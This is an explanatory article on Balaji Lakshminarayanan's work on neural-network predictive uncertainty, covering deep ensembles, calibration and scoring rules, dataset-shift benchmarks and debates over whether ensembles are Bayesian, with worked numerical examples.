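# Balaji Lakshminarayanan's influence on uncertainty and robustness research

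## Who Lakshminarayanan is and what his field measures

Balaji Lakshminarayanan is a machine-learning researcher who works on predictive uncertainty, which is how unsure a neural network is about a particular prediction, expressed as a probability distribution over the possible answers. He and two colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which estimate that uncertainty by averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. The method became a standard baseline. He also co-wrote a 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods on data that had shifted from the training distribution and, with Jie Ren, Jeremiah Liu, Stanislav Fort and others, developed ways to detect inputs unlike the training data.

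### Career

Lakshminarayanan took his doctorate at the Gatsby Unit of University College London, where he worked with the statistician Yee Whye Teh. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists his thesis as *Decision trees and forests: a probabilistic perspective* (2016). A paper he wrote with Daniel Roy and Teh the same year has "when Uncertainty Matters" in its title. A forest averages the output of many randomised decision trees, so he had worked with averages of randomised models before he tried the idea on neural networks.

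He went from the Gatsby Unit to DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. While he was there, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) set out the method he is best known for. He later moved to Google Brain, then a separate research group within Google. His Google Research staff page, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, lists his interests there as uncertainty estimation, robustness and their applications. By 2021 he was a staff research scientist. According to AMLD's *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, a speaker page for a conference in Lausanne that year, he had co-organised several workshops called "Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning" and served as an area chair, overseeing the review of submissions, at four of the field's main conferences.

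Nearly all of this work is joint. In the dblp list, he is first author on the deep ensembles paper and last author on the best-known papers with Ren, Liu and Fort. The last author on a machine learning paper is usually a senior one, but who had which idea can't be inferred from author order.

### Why a model should signal its doubt

In the abstract of his 2022 talk *Building neural networks that know what they don’t know*, Lakshminarayanan argued that good uncertainty estimates are important for knowing when to trust a model, "especially for safe deployment" where the data in use can differ from the training data. Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan illustrated the idea in a 2020 NeurIPS tutorial, *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, with a flow chart for a network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The clinic accepts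 the network's prediction if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person.

The same screening example shows why the probabilities have to be right as well as the diagnoses. Tran and colleagues set a penalty of 10 for calling a diseased eye healthy and 1 for calling a healthy eye diseased. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected penalty is 10*p* for answering "healthy" and 1 − *p* for answering "diseased", so "healthy" is the better answer only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose the true probability for some patient is 15% and an overconfident network puts it at 5%. The clinic sends the patient home at an expected penalty of 1.5, when the expected penalty for a referral would have been 0.85. The network's prediction that the eye was probably healthy was correct, but its probability was low enough to lead the clinic to the wrong decision.

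Overconfidence is a recurring concern in his papers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote that overconfident wrong predictions "can be harmful or offensive", citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey of ways in which machine-learning systems might cause accidents. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, a 2019 paper he wrote with Nalisnick, Matsukawa and others, starts from the observation that a deployed network may receive inputs from a different distribution than its training data, and that researchers can easily find or construct inputs on which a network is highly confident and wrong. The 2020 tutorial gives the examples of self-driving cars at night or near construction works, dialogue systems that receive a request outside their scope, and classifiers of genetic sequences that encounter an organism missing from their training data.

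Dermatology is perhaps the clearest case for letting a classifier abstain. Many skin conditions are too rare for a classifier to learn individually, but together they are common enough to matter in a clinic. In a 2021 paper, Abhijit Guha Roy, Ren, Lakshminarayanan and others gave the classifier several extra "abstention" classes so that it could avoid labeling an unfamiliar condition as a familiar one.

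### Kinds of uncertainty, kinds of shift

An imaginary classifier labels photographs of skin conditions as eczema, psoriasis or ringworm. For one photograph, it gives these classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its prediction is eczema, and its confidence is 0.7, the largest of the three probabilities.

Part of the missing 0.3 may arise because the photograph is blurred or because the rash is one on which dermatologists themselves disagree. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Another million photographs of the same quality would not remove it, but Tran and colleagues add that extra information about the same case can reduce it. A second photograph from another angle or a skin scraping might settle the diagnosis.

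The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. If the training set holds only a handful of photographs of psoriasis on dark skin, many different networks will fit that set equally well but make different predictions for the next such patient. More photographs of that kind would make their predictions agree. An ordinary network hides these differences because training produces a single set of weights, and so a single prediction for each patient. Tran and colleagues state on one slide that such a network has no model uncertainty, only data uncertainty.

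Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence, across many predictions. Suppose a classifier labels some photographs with 80% confidence. It is calibrated at that level if it is right on 80 of every 100, overconfident if it is right on 65, and underconfident if it is right on 90. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stressed that calibration is separate from accuracy, since a network can be accurate but badly calibrated, or inaccurate but well calibrated.

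All of this can hold in the hospital that supplied the training photographs and fail in the next one. Dataset shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Tran and colleagues write it as a difference between two joint distributions of inputs *x* and labels *y*, and the form of the shift depends on which part moves:

- In covariate shift the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. The new hospital uses a cheaper camera, and eczema is still eczema.
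- In label shift the frequencies of the classes change while each class looks as it did before. Ringworm goes round the local schools, and a tenth of the cases becomes a third.
- In open-set recognition new classes appear. A patient arrives with a melanoma.

The tutorial slides apply "out-of-distribution" to all of these. Papers on detection mostly reserve the term out-of-distribution (OOD) input for something from a different source than the training data, often belonging to none of the known classes, such as the melanoma or an accidental photograph of the carpet. An ordinary classifier's three probabilities must add up to 1, so it has to classify even the carpet as some mixture of eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. The best possible output is an even split, but networks often strongly favour one class. Tran and colleagues reproduced images from a 2014 paper that were unrecognisable to people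 but that a network had classified with more than 99.5% confidence.

### Putting numbers on uncertainty

The data for a photograph record what the condition turned out to be, but not how uncertain a model should have been, so researchers score the model's stated probabilities against outcomes. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the model states the true probabilities. Two such rules appear in almost every paper in this field.

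The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the rash is eczema, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores −ln 0.7 = 0.357. Lower scores are better, and how the model splits the remaining 0.3 between the other two classes doesn't affect the score.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, here (1, 0, 0). The same prediction scores (0.7 − 1)² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, and lower is again better.

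A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a model that reports the true probabilities. Suppose that among photographs like this one, eczema, psoriasis and ringworm occur in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that predicts those numbers has an average NLL of 0.80, where lower is better. A more confident model that predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) does better when the answer is eczema, but so much worse in the other cases that its average is 0.97. A model that gives a third to each class averages 1.10. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pointed out that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is equivalent to the NLL and so already a proper scoring rule, which makes it a reasonable starting point for uncertainty.

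The two rules differ most in how they punish confident mistakes. In each row below the true condition is eczema.

| Prediction (eczema, psoriasis, ringworm) | NLL | Brier score, summed | Brier score, divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.357 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.916 | 0.54 | 0.180 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 4.605 | 1.94 | 0.647 |
| (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) | 6.908 | 1.99 | 0.665 |

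Between the last two rows, the NLL rises by 2.3 while the Brier score hardly changes. The NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident wrong predictions can dominate an average over thousands of photographs. Tran and colleagues note the drawback that the NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities.

The last column is there because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the Brier score by the number of classes, while others leave it as a sum. With three classes the two versions differ by a factor of three, but with ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, dividing would turn the same summed score of 0.14 into 0.00014. Brier scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same data. The tutorial slides give the score a range of 0 to 1, but the summed form can reach 2.

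Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the skin classifier labels 200 photographs. On 100 it has 90% confidence and gets 70 right, a gap of 0.20. On the other 100 it has 60% confidence and gets 60 right, a gap of zero. Each group is half the total, so the ECE is 0.10. A clinic that accepts every prediction above 80% confidence would expect 10 mistakes in the first group but get 30.

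A low ECE is weak evidence by itself because a model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. Tran and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 0.3 for each of ten cases, three of which are positive. The skin classifier could likewise be calibrated if it ignored the photograph and output how common each condition is in the clinic. A table that reports ECE should therefore also report accuracy or a proper scoring rule.

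OOD inputs need a different measure because no probability the classifier gives for the carpet is correct. Researchers instead test whether the model is less sure about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. Low confidence can indicate this, as can high entropy, which means the probabilities are spread more evenly over the classes. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the classifier has confidence 0.9 and 0.6 on two rashes it knows, and 0.7 and 0.4 on two photographs of carpet. Confidence is lower on the carpet in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

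### What was on offer around 2017

Researchers had a few established ways to improve scores on these measures. The most principled was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set and averages its predictions over that distribution. Exact computation is impractical for all but small networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that the approximations were harder to implement and slower to train than non-Bayesian networks, and that their results depended on the quality of the approximation and the choice of prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

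Temperature scaling needed the least computation. It divides a trained network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 changes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into roughly (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) without changing the diagnosis. The temperature is fitted on held-out photographs, which normally come from the same hospital as the training set, so it may be wrong for another hospital.

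Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which was popular because it took almost no extra work. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Gal and Ghahramani kept it on at test time, ran the same input through the network many times and averaged the predictions, which they interpreted as an approximation to a Bayesian network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that interpretation when the dropout rate is not tuned on the training data, because they argued that any sensible approximation to the Bayesian answer has to depend on the data. They thought it more plausible that dropout works as an average over many networks with shared weights, which led them to try averaging networks with separate weights.

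## Deep ensembles and how they became the default baseline

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues posted their paper on deep ensembles in December 2016 and presented it a year later at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The method needs little change to ordinary training.

### The recipe

Each network minimises a proper scoring rule. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, nothing changes. A regression network, which predicts a number such as a house price, normally outputs one value and minimises its squared error, so it gives no indication of how far off it might be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had it output two values, a mean μ and a variance σ². They trained it on the NLL of the true value *y* under a normal distribution with that mean and variance:

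NLL = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises a small one when the mean is wrong. If the mean is off by 2, the two terms add up to 2.00 for a variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The sum is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4, so training moves the predicted variance towards the typical squared error for similar inputs.

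The second ingredient, adversarial training, was optional. It adds a copy of each training example, shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and trains the network to give the copy the same answer. The aim was to make predictions change smoothly around the training data. The recommended shift was 1% of the input range, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255.

The method then trains an ensemble of networks, five by default. Each starts from different random weights and trains on all the data in a different random order. Random forests often use bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse in these experiments. Neural networks have many different good solutions, and the random starts produced enough variety without bagging.

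For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. Suppose three skin classifiers receive the photograph of the carpet. One gives eczema 90%, another gives psoriasis 90% and the third gives ringworm 90%, with 5% for each of the other two classes. The average is one third for each class, though no single classifier gave an even split.

For regression with *M* networks, the combined mean and variance are:

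μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

If five networks predict means of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with variance 1, the combined mean is 3. Adding each network's variance to its squared mean gives 2, 5, 10, 17 and 26, which average 12, and subtracting 3² leaves a combined variance of 3. Of this, 1 is the noise variance that each network predicted and 2 is the variance of the five means. If all five networks had predicted a mean of 3, the combined variance would have been 1.

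### What the first experiments found

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran their largest test on ImageNet, leaving out adversarial training to save computation. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's most probable class is wrong.

| Networks | Top-1 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks delivered nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did, on both measures, which makes five a sensible default.

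Lakshminarayanan and his coauthors compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate Bayesian method, on ten regression datasets. The ensemble had the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on eight datasets and was within the margin of error on the other two. Its mean predictions were sometimes worse. On the yacht dataset, its root-mean-square error was 1.58, against 1.02 for probabilistic backpropagation, although its NLL was clearly better. The researchers thought this was probably because they had trained the ensemble to minimize NLL rather than squared error.

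The tests on unfamiliar classes probably did more for the method's reputation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then showed them letters. Since no digit was correct, the best output was to give equal probability to every digit. As they added networks, the ensemble's predictions on letters spread across the digits much faster than those of Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed nearly certain about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The ensemble also did better than dropout when the networks were trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects.

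Adversarial training helped less consistently. It improved results on the handwritten digits at every ensemble size, but on house numbers it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

### Why random starts are enough

None of this explained why random starts work so well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, looked for the answer in the loss landscape, where the training loss is the height above each possible setting of the weights. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. They suspected that common Bayesian approximations describe the uncertainty around the bottom of one valley, while separately trained networks end in different valleys and compute different functions. Fort and Hu contributed equally, and Lakshminarayanan was the corresponding author.

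Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, so Fort and colleagues compared predictions. They generated variants of one trained network by stepping in random directions, applying dropout, or sampling from one of two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the last stretch of training. They then compared the original network's predictions with those of the variants and of networks trained from other random starts.

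Fort and colleagues measured diversity as the fraction of test images on which a network and the original chose different labels, divided by the network's error rate. The division matters because a network that makes more errors tends to differ from the original on more images. A network with 90% accuracy that differs from the original on 8% of images scores 0.8, and so does a network with 60% accuracy that differs on 32%. They then plotted this score against accuracy.

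Variants of the original network gained diversity only by losing accuracy. Networks trained from other random starts were as accurate as the original and much more diverse, and the gap widened on harder datasets and with stronger networks. Independent networks' predictions also differed more on unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on photographs of objects were shown house numbers, the average divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.153 for snapshots from one training run, and 0.034 for samples from the simpler of the two normal distributions.

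There is strong evidence, at least for image classifiers, that networks trained from different random initializations learn different functions. Fort and colleagues also attributed ensembles' good performance on shifted data to this diversity, an explanation that later critics challenged.

### From baseline to gold standard

The NeurIPS reviewers were not especially impressed by the deep ensembles paper. One wrote that the approach was "based on well-known models and techniques", but also that nobody had applied it to predictive uncertainty and that it "could serve as a good benchmark in future". Another considered adversarial training the weakest part of the paper. Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues offered a "simple yet strong baseline" and a set of tests to go with it. They didn't claim to have invented ensembles of networks, which people already used to raise accuracy in competitions.

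Both reviewers turned out to be right. Fort and colleagues dropped adversarial training three years later, and since then deep ensembles have mostly been described as an average over networks trained from different random starts. The method also did very well as a benchmark. Paper Digest, a service that ranks papers by influence, placed Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' paper ninth among NeurIPS 2017 papers in its March 2026 edition, though its page gives no citation count.

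Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" in their July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. They base this on two comparisons that they describe as independent, but Lakshminarayanan co-wrote one of them, the 2019 study of shifted data. They also cite work in which the ensembles' advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

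Much of this influence consists of other researchers comparing their methods with ensembles. For example, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) includes an ensemble of three fine-tuned language models among its baselines.

 It puts the ensemble's memory use at about three times that of a single model, against 1.003 times for its own method.

There is less evidence that deployed systems use deep ensembles. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) state that practitioners deploy ensembles in many real-world settings, but two of the three works they cite for this appear later in the paper as examples of model-based reinforcement learning, which is a research area and not a product.

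Researchers use deep ensembles inside new systems, usually in a form that takes less compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. Several adapters on one model form an ensemble that takes little compute. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes five adapters trained from different random seeds. The amount their answers differ in meaning is an estimate of the uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers adapter ensembles for reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses an adapter ensemble to choose training examples.

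The loss-landscape study gives a reason to be wary of this shortcut, since all the adapters sit on one trained network. To measure the lost diversity directly, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained character-level language models that shared the first part of their training and then separated, and recorded how much averaging lowered the loss. By their fitted formula, models that separate halfway through lose about 63% of the benefit that fully separate models get. Adapters had two to four times less diversity than full copies branched from the same point. Other researchers have reported good diversity from adapter ensembles in classification, but they compared them with fine-tuned models that also shared a starting network.

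### Would one larger network do?

The most obvious objection to deep ensembles is that five networks need five times the computation, memory and storage of one. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the comparison with Monte Carlo dropout was unfair because another dropout sample takes one pass through a trained network, while another ensemble member takes a whole training run. The same reviewer conceded that the ensemble performed better even with fewer members. The networks can train in parallel, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested distilling the ensemble into one smaller model. Lakshminarayanan later worked on SNGP, a single network meant to give similar uncertainty estimates with less computation and memory.

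Abe and colleagues asked why someone with the resources to train four networks shouldn't train one bigger network instead. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image classifiers with a single wider ResNet-18. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on familiar test images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains over a single standard-width ResNet-18, measured image by image, had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one.

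Abe and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar data in itself makes an ensemble's members disagree more. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the disagreement between them. Disagreement did rise on shifted data, but it was almost the same for familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally unsure. The rise came from each member becoming less sure, which can also happen with a single network. On this evidence, the case of the three skin classifiers, each certain of a different answer, would be no more typical of shifted images than of familiar ones.

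The shifted datasets in these experiments contained new or corrupted images of the same classes as the training data, not unknown classes such as letters shown to a digit classifier. The results therefore seriously challenge the claim that disagreement explains robustness to shift, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it helps with unknown classes.

Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training one model to match an ensemble "is not always straightforward". Training a working network four more times takes less effort than finding a larger design that trains well.

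Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, gave the objection a mathematical form. Cunningham and Pleiss had also worked on the 2022 study. The three analysed random-feature regressors, simplified models in which only the last layer is trained, on top of fixed random features. They proved that when such models have more features than training examples and little or no regularisation, averaging infinitely many of them gives the same prediction as one infinitely wide model.

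The variance among the members is therefore the expected squared difference between a model of finite width and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change with a bigger model. Under the special assumption that the features follow normal distributions, this variance is proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty. Otherwise the two can differ a great deal, and Dern and colleagues advise caution about ensemble variance in safety-critical uses. Their proof doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, which learn their features, and their supporting experiments with real networks were small.

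Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reached a more favourable view of ensembles in language models. They separated a model's avoidable error into a part that averaging removes and a part that all members share. Disagreement among members doesn't reveal the shared part, because they all make the same mistake. Both parts shrink as models grow, but at different rates. In one family of models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the removable part by about 31% and the shared part by about 42%. Averaging should therefore remove a growing share of the avoidable error, and beyond some size, splitting a fixed budget among several models should work better than using it all on one.

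That is still mostly a forecast. In their comparisons at equal budgets, most ensembles had a higher loss than the single larger model, though the gap generally narrowed with size. Some ensembles had a lower loss on specialised material such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where the members disagreed more.

### Is it Bayesian after all?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian because Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the chosen family is true and shifts probability towards it as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining all its members, which can help when no model in the family is right.

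Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, replied that people had mistaken deep ensembles for a competitor to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, developed the argument. For them, the defining feature of a Bayesian prediction is that it averages over all settings of the weights *w*, in proportion to their probability given the data *D*:

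p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Ordinary training replaces this integral with a single setting of the weights. A conventional approximation uses many settings from around one solution, but they add little because their predictions are similar. An ensemble uses only a few settings, but they come from different solutions and contribute different predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argued that a good estimate of the integral doesn't require faithful samples from p(w | D), and found that ensembles could approximate the Bayesian prediction better than standard Bayesian methods did. Their method, MultiSWAG, samples around each of several separately trained networks, which fits the finding of Fort and colleagues that local sampling and training from separate starting points have complementary benefits.

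Experiments by Abe and colleagues are evidence against a strict version of this Bayesian reading. Under exact Bayesian inference, models disagree more on unfamiliar data, even after allowing for each model's own uncertainty, but the ensembles they tested did not show this increase. They concluded that ensemble members shouldn't be treated as true samples from the Bayesian posterior, but they did not reject the idea that an ensemble is a biased approximation of it.

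Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) formally connected deep ensembles to Bayesian methods in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. They searched for the best probability distribution over weights rather than the best single set of weights, trading average loss against distance from a reference distribution. With the NLL as the loss and a particular measure of distance, the best distribution is exactly the Bayesian one. Deep ensembles and several Bayesian methods all tackle this general problem, with different choices of distance and search procedure. Standard deep ensembles, however, lack the strictly convex objective that would guarantee a unique best distribution, so Wild and colleagues proposed a modified ensemble, with interacting members, whose objective is strictly convex.

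Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, claimed a full equivalence between deep ensembles and empirical Bayes, in which the data determine the prior. If every member has reached the highest possible likelihood on the training data, and the prior puts all its probability on those members in equal shares, then the data favour none of them over the others and the Bayesian answer is the plain average. The proof is short and correct under its assumptions, but the result depends almost entirely on the prior, which hardly reflects what anyone believed beforehand because it rules out every network except the ones that training happened to find.

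These reinterpretations don't change the computation, but they affect how much a user may infer from the members' disagreement. On that question, the experiments on shifted data are stronger evidence than the Bayesian label. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) list deep ensembles among approximate Bayesian techniques and add that the link to Bayesian methods comes "with certain caveats".

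## Testing uncertainty on shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. A blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label, so a researcher can check whether a model's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. This check was not possible with the letters that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed to a digit classifier, because no digit is the correct label for a letter. Ovadia and Fertig contributed equally to the 2019 paper, and Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek were the corresponding authors.

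### The procedure

Training is conventional. Each model learns from ordinary data, and the researchers tune settings such as the learning rate on held-out ordinary data (they skipped this tuning on ImageNet). Shifted data plays no part until testing, which has three steps:

1. Score the model on the ordinary test set.
2. Score it on altered versions of that test set, making the alteration stronger each time.
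3. Show it data from a completely different source.

For inputs with correct labels, Ovadia and colleagues recorded accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE. For data from a different source, they looked at confidence and entropy. They also mixed familiar and unfamiliar inputs, counted every answer to an unfamiliar one as wrong, and plotted accuracy among the predictions above each confidence level. They expected accuracy to fall as the shift grew. Ideally, uncertainty would rise correspondingly, keeping calibration the same and showing users that the model had become less accurate.

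"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" compared a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method that learns both a value and a spread for each weight. It also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they treat only the last layer as uncertain.

Ovadia and colleagues altered photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using artificial corruptions such as blur and pixelation that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had published. They used 16 types of corruption at five strengths, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. For CIFAR-10, they used pictures of house numbers as the completely different data.

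Other kinds of data needed other kinds of shift:

- **Newsgroup posts.** The classifier learned ten of 20 discussion topics. Posts on the other ten served as shifted data, and sentences from an unrelated text collection as completely different data. None of the classifier's ten answers is right for a post on an unseen topic, so this "shift" is really a test with new classes.
- **Ad clicks.** The model predicted whether someone would click on an advertisement, using a dataset of 37 million examples with 26 categorical features each. To create shift, the researchers replaced category values at random with a fixed probability. This roughly imitates the way that categories appear and disappear over time.
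- **Bacterial DNA.** The classifier learned ten classes of bacteria and then received sequences from 60 others, in a dataset that Ren and others had built for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### What happened to calibration

The table gives median scores over all the altered versions of each test set. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE | Ad clicks Brier | Ad clicks ECE |
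|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.100 |

The Brier scores here are evidently plain sums, although the paper's formula divides by the number of classes.

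The main lesson, drawn from temperature scaling, is that good calibration on ordinary data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) had found temperature scaling "surprisingly effective" on most datasets. Ovadia and colleagues confirmed that it works well on ordinary and slightly corrupted test images, but found that its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption grew.

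Suppose a network's average confidence on ordinary photographs is 95%, but its accuracy is 90%. A fitted temperature lowers its average confidence to 90%. Blurring the photographs then reduces accuracy to 60%, but average confidence falls only to 80%. The network is now overconfident by 20 points, which testing on the held-out ordinary photographs would not have revealed.

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted photographs, with a median ECE well below the plain network's. On ad clicks, it made both the Brier score and ECE worse. Every method scored poorly on ad clicks. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a model that always predicted a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of about 0.375. The plain network's median score was worse than that, and the ensemble's was only slightly better.

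### How far the ensembles led

Ensembles had the lowest median Brier score on all three datasets in the table. On the newsgroup posts, only ensembles were consistently less confident about the unseen topics than about the familiar ones. They also did best on bacterial DNA, but still poorly. When familiar and unfamiliar bacteria were mixed, fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

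On MNIST, where the shift consisted of rotating or moving the digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. It did not keep this advantage on other data. Its median Brier score was 0.363 on CIFAR-10, worse than both dropout and ensembles, and 0.512 on ad clicks, the worst of any method. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the ranking on MNIST is a poor guide to the ranking on other datasets, which is a problem for the many papers that test new methods on MNIST.

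Dropout had a lower median ECE than ensembles on CIFAR-10 (0.034 against 0.037) and on ad clicks (0.085 against 0.100). It also had a better Brier score than ensembles on ad clicks once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the category values. The plain network also had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble on ad clicks. On ImageNet, dropout had a better ECE than the plain network but a worse median Brier score, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling".

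An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so it might do better only because it is larger. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. This evidence is useful, but the sizes were not matched, because doubling the filters throughout a network gives it only about four times as many weights. Abe and colleagues later found that a suitably widened network could match an ensemble of four.

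### Who reused the procedure

Ovadia and colleagues released their code and their models' predictions, so other researchers could score a new method against the old ones without retraining them. The most direct successor to this 2019 study was *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), which provided maintained implementations of 19 methods across nine tasks. Five of the nine researchers behind the 2019 study worked on it, including Lakshminarayanan and Snoek. Nado, Band and colleagues called earlier benchmarks, including the 2019 one, "unmaintained" because they had been written to produce findings, not as software for others to build on.

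Uncertainty Baselines kept the central idea of training models on ordinary data and scoring them on both ordinary and shifted data. Its ImageNet results cover the corrupted images, a newly collected test set and a set of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. It also measures running time and how well a model does when it can refer uncertain cases elsewhere. *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), by researchers outside the group, extended this kind of comparison to models that learn from unlabelled data and credited the earlier work with good source code and fair comparisons.

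*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), with Lakshminarayanan as last author, included shifted data in a much larger evaluation covering ten types of task and 40 datasets. The researchers argued that earlier work had focused too narrowly on accuracy and calibration error on ImageNet and its corrupted versions. They cited the 2019 study as an example, so this was partly self-criticism. The new tests measure whether a model can learn from a few examples, choose which examples to have labelled, and reproduce the disagreement among human labellers. One medical test uses retinal scans, with one shift between countries and another towards more severe disease than the training set contained.

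Plex is also the name of the models that Tran and colleagues built to pass these tests. Each starts from a large pretrained network and adds a computationally efficient form of ensembling and a modified last layer. On shifted image datasets, these additions lowered ECE by about three percentage points compared with the pretrained network alone. A simpler factor, how well a model fitted its pretraining data, also mattered a great deal. Across the image models, those with lower training loss on that data were almost always more reliable, with a correlation of −0.98 between loss and the overall reliability score. For the uncertainty tasks alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.76.

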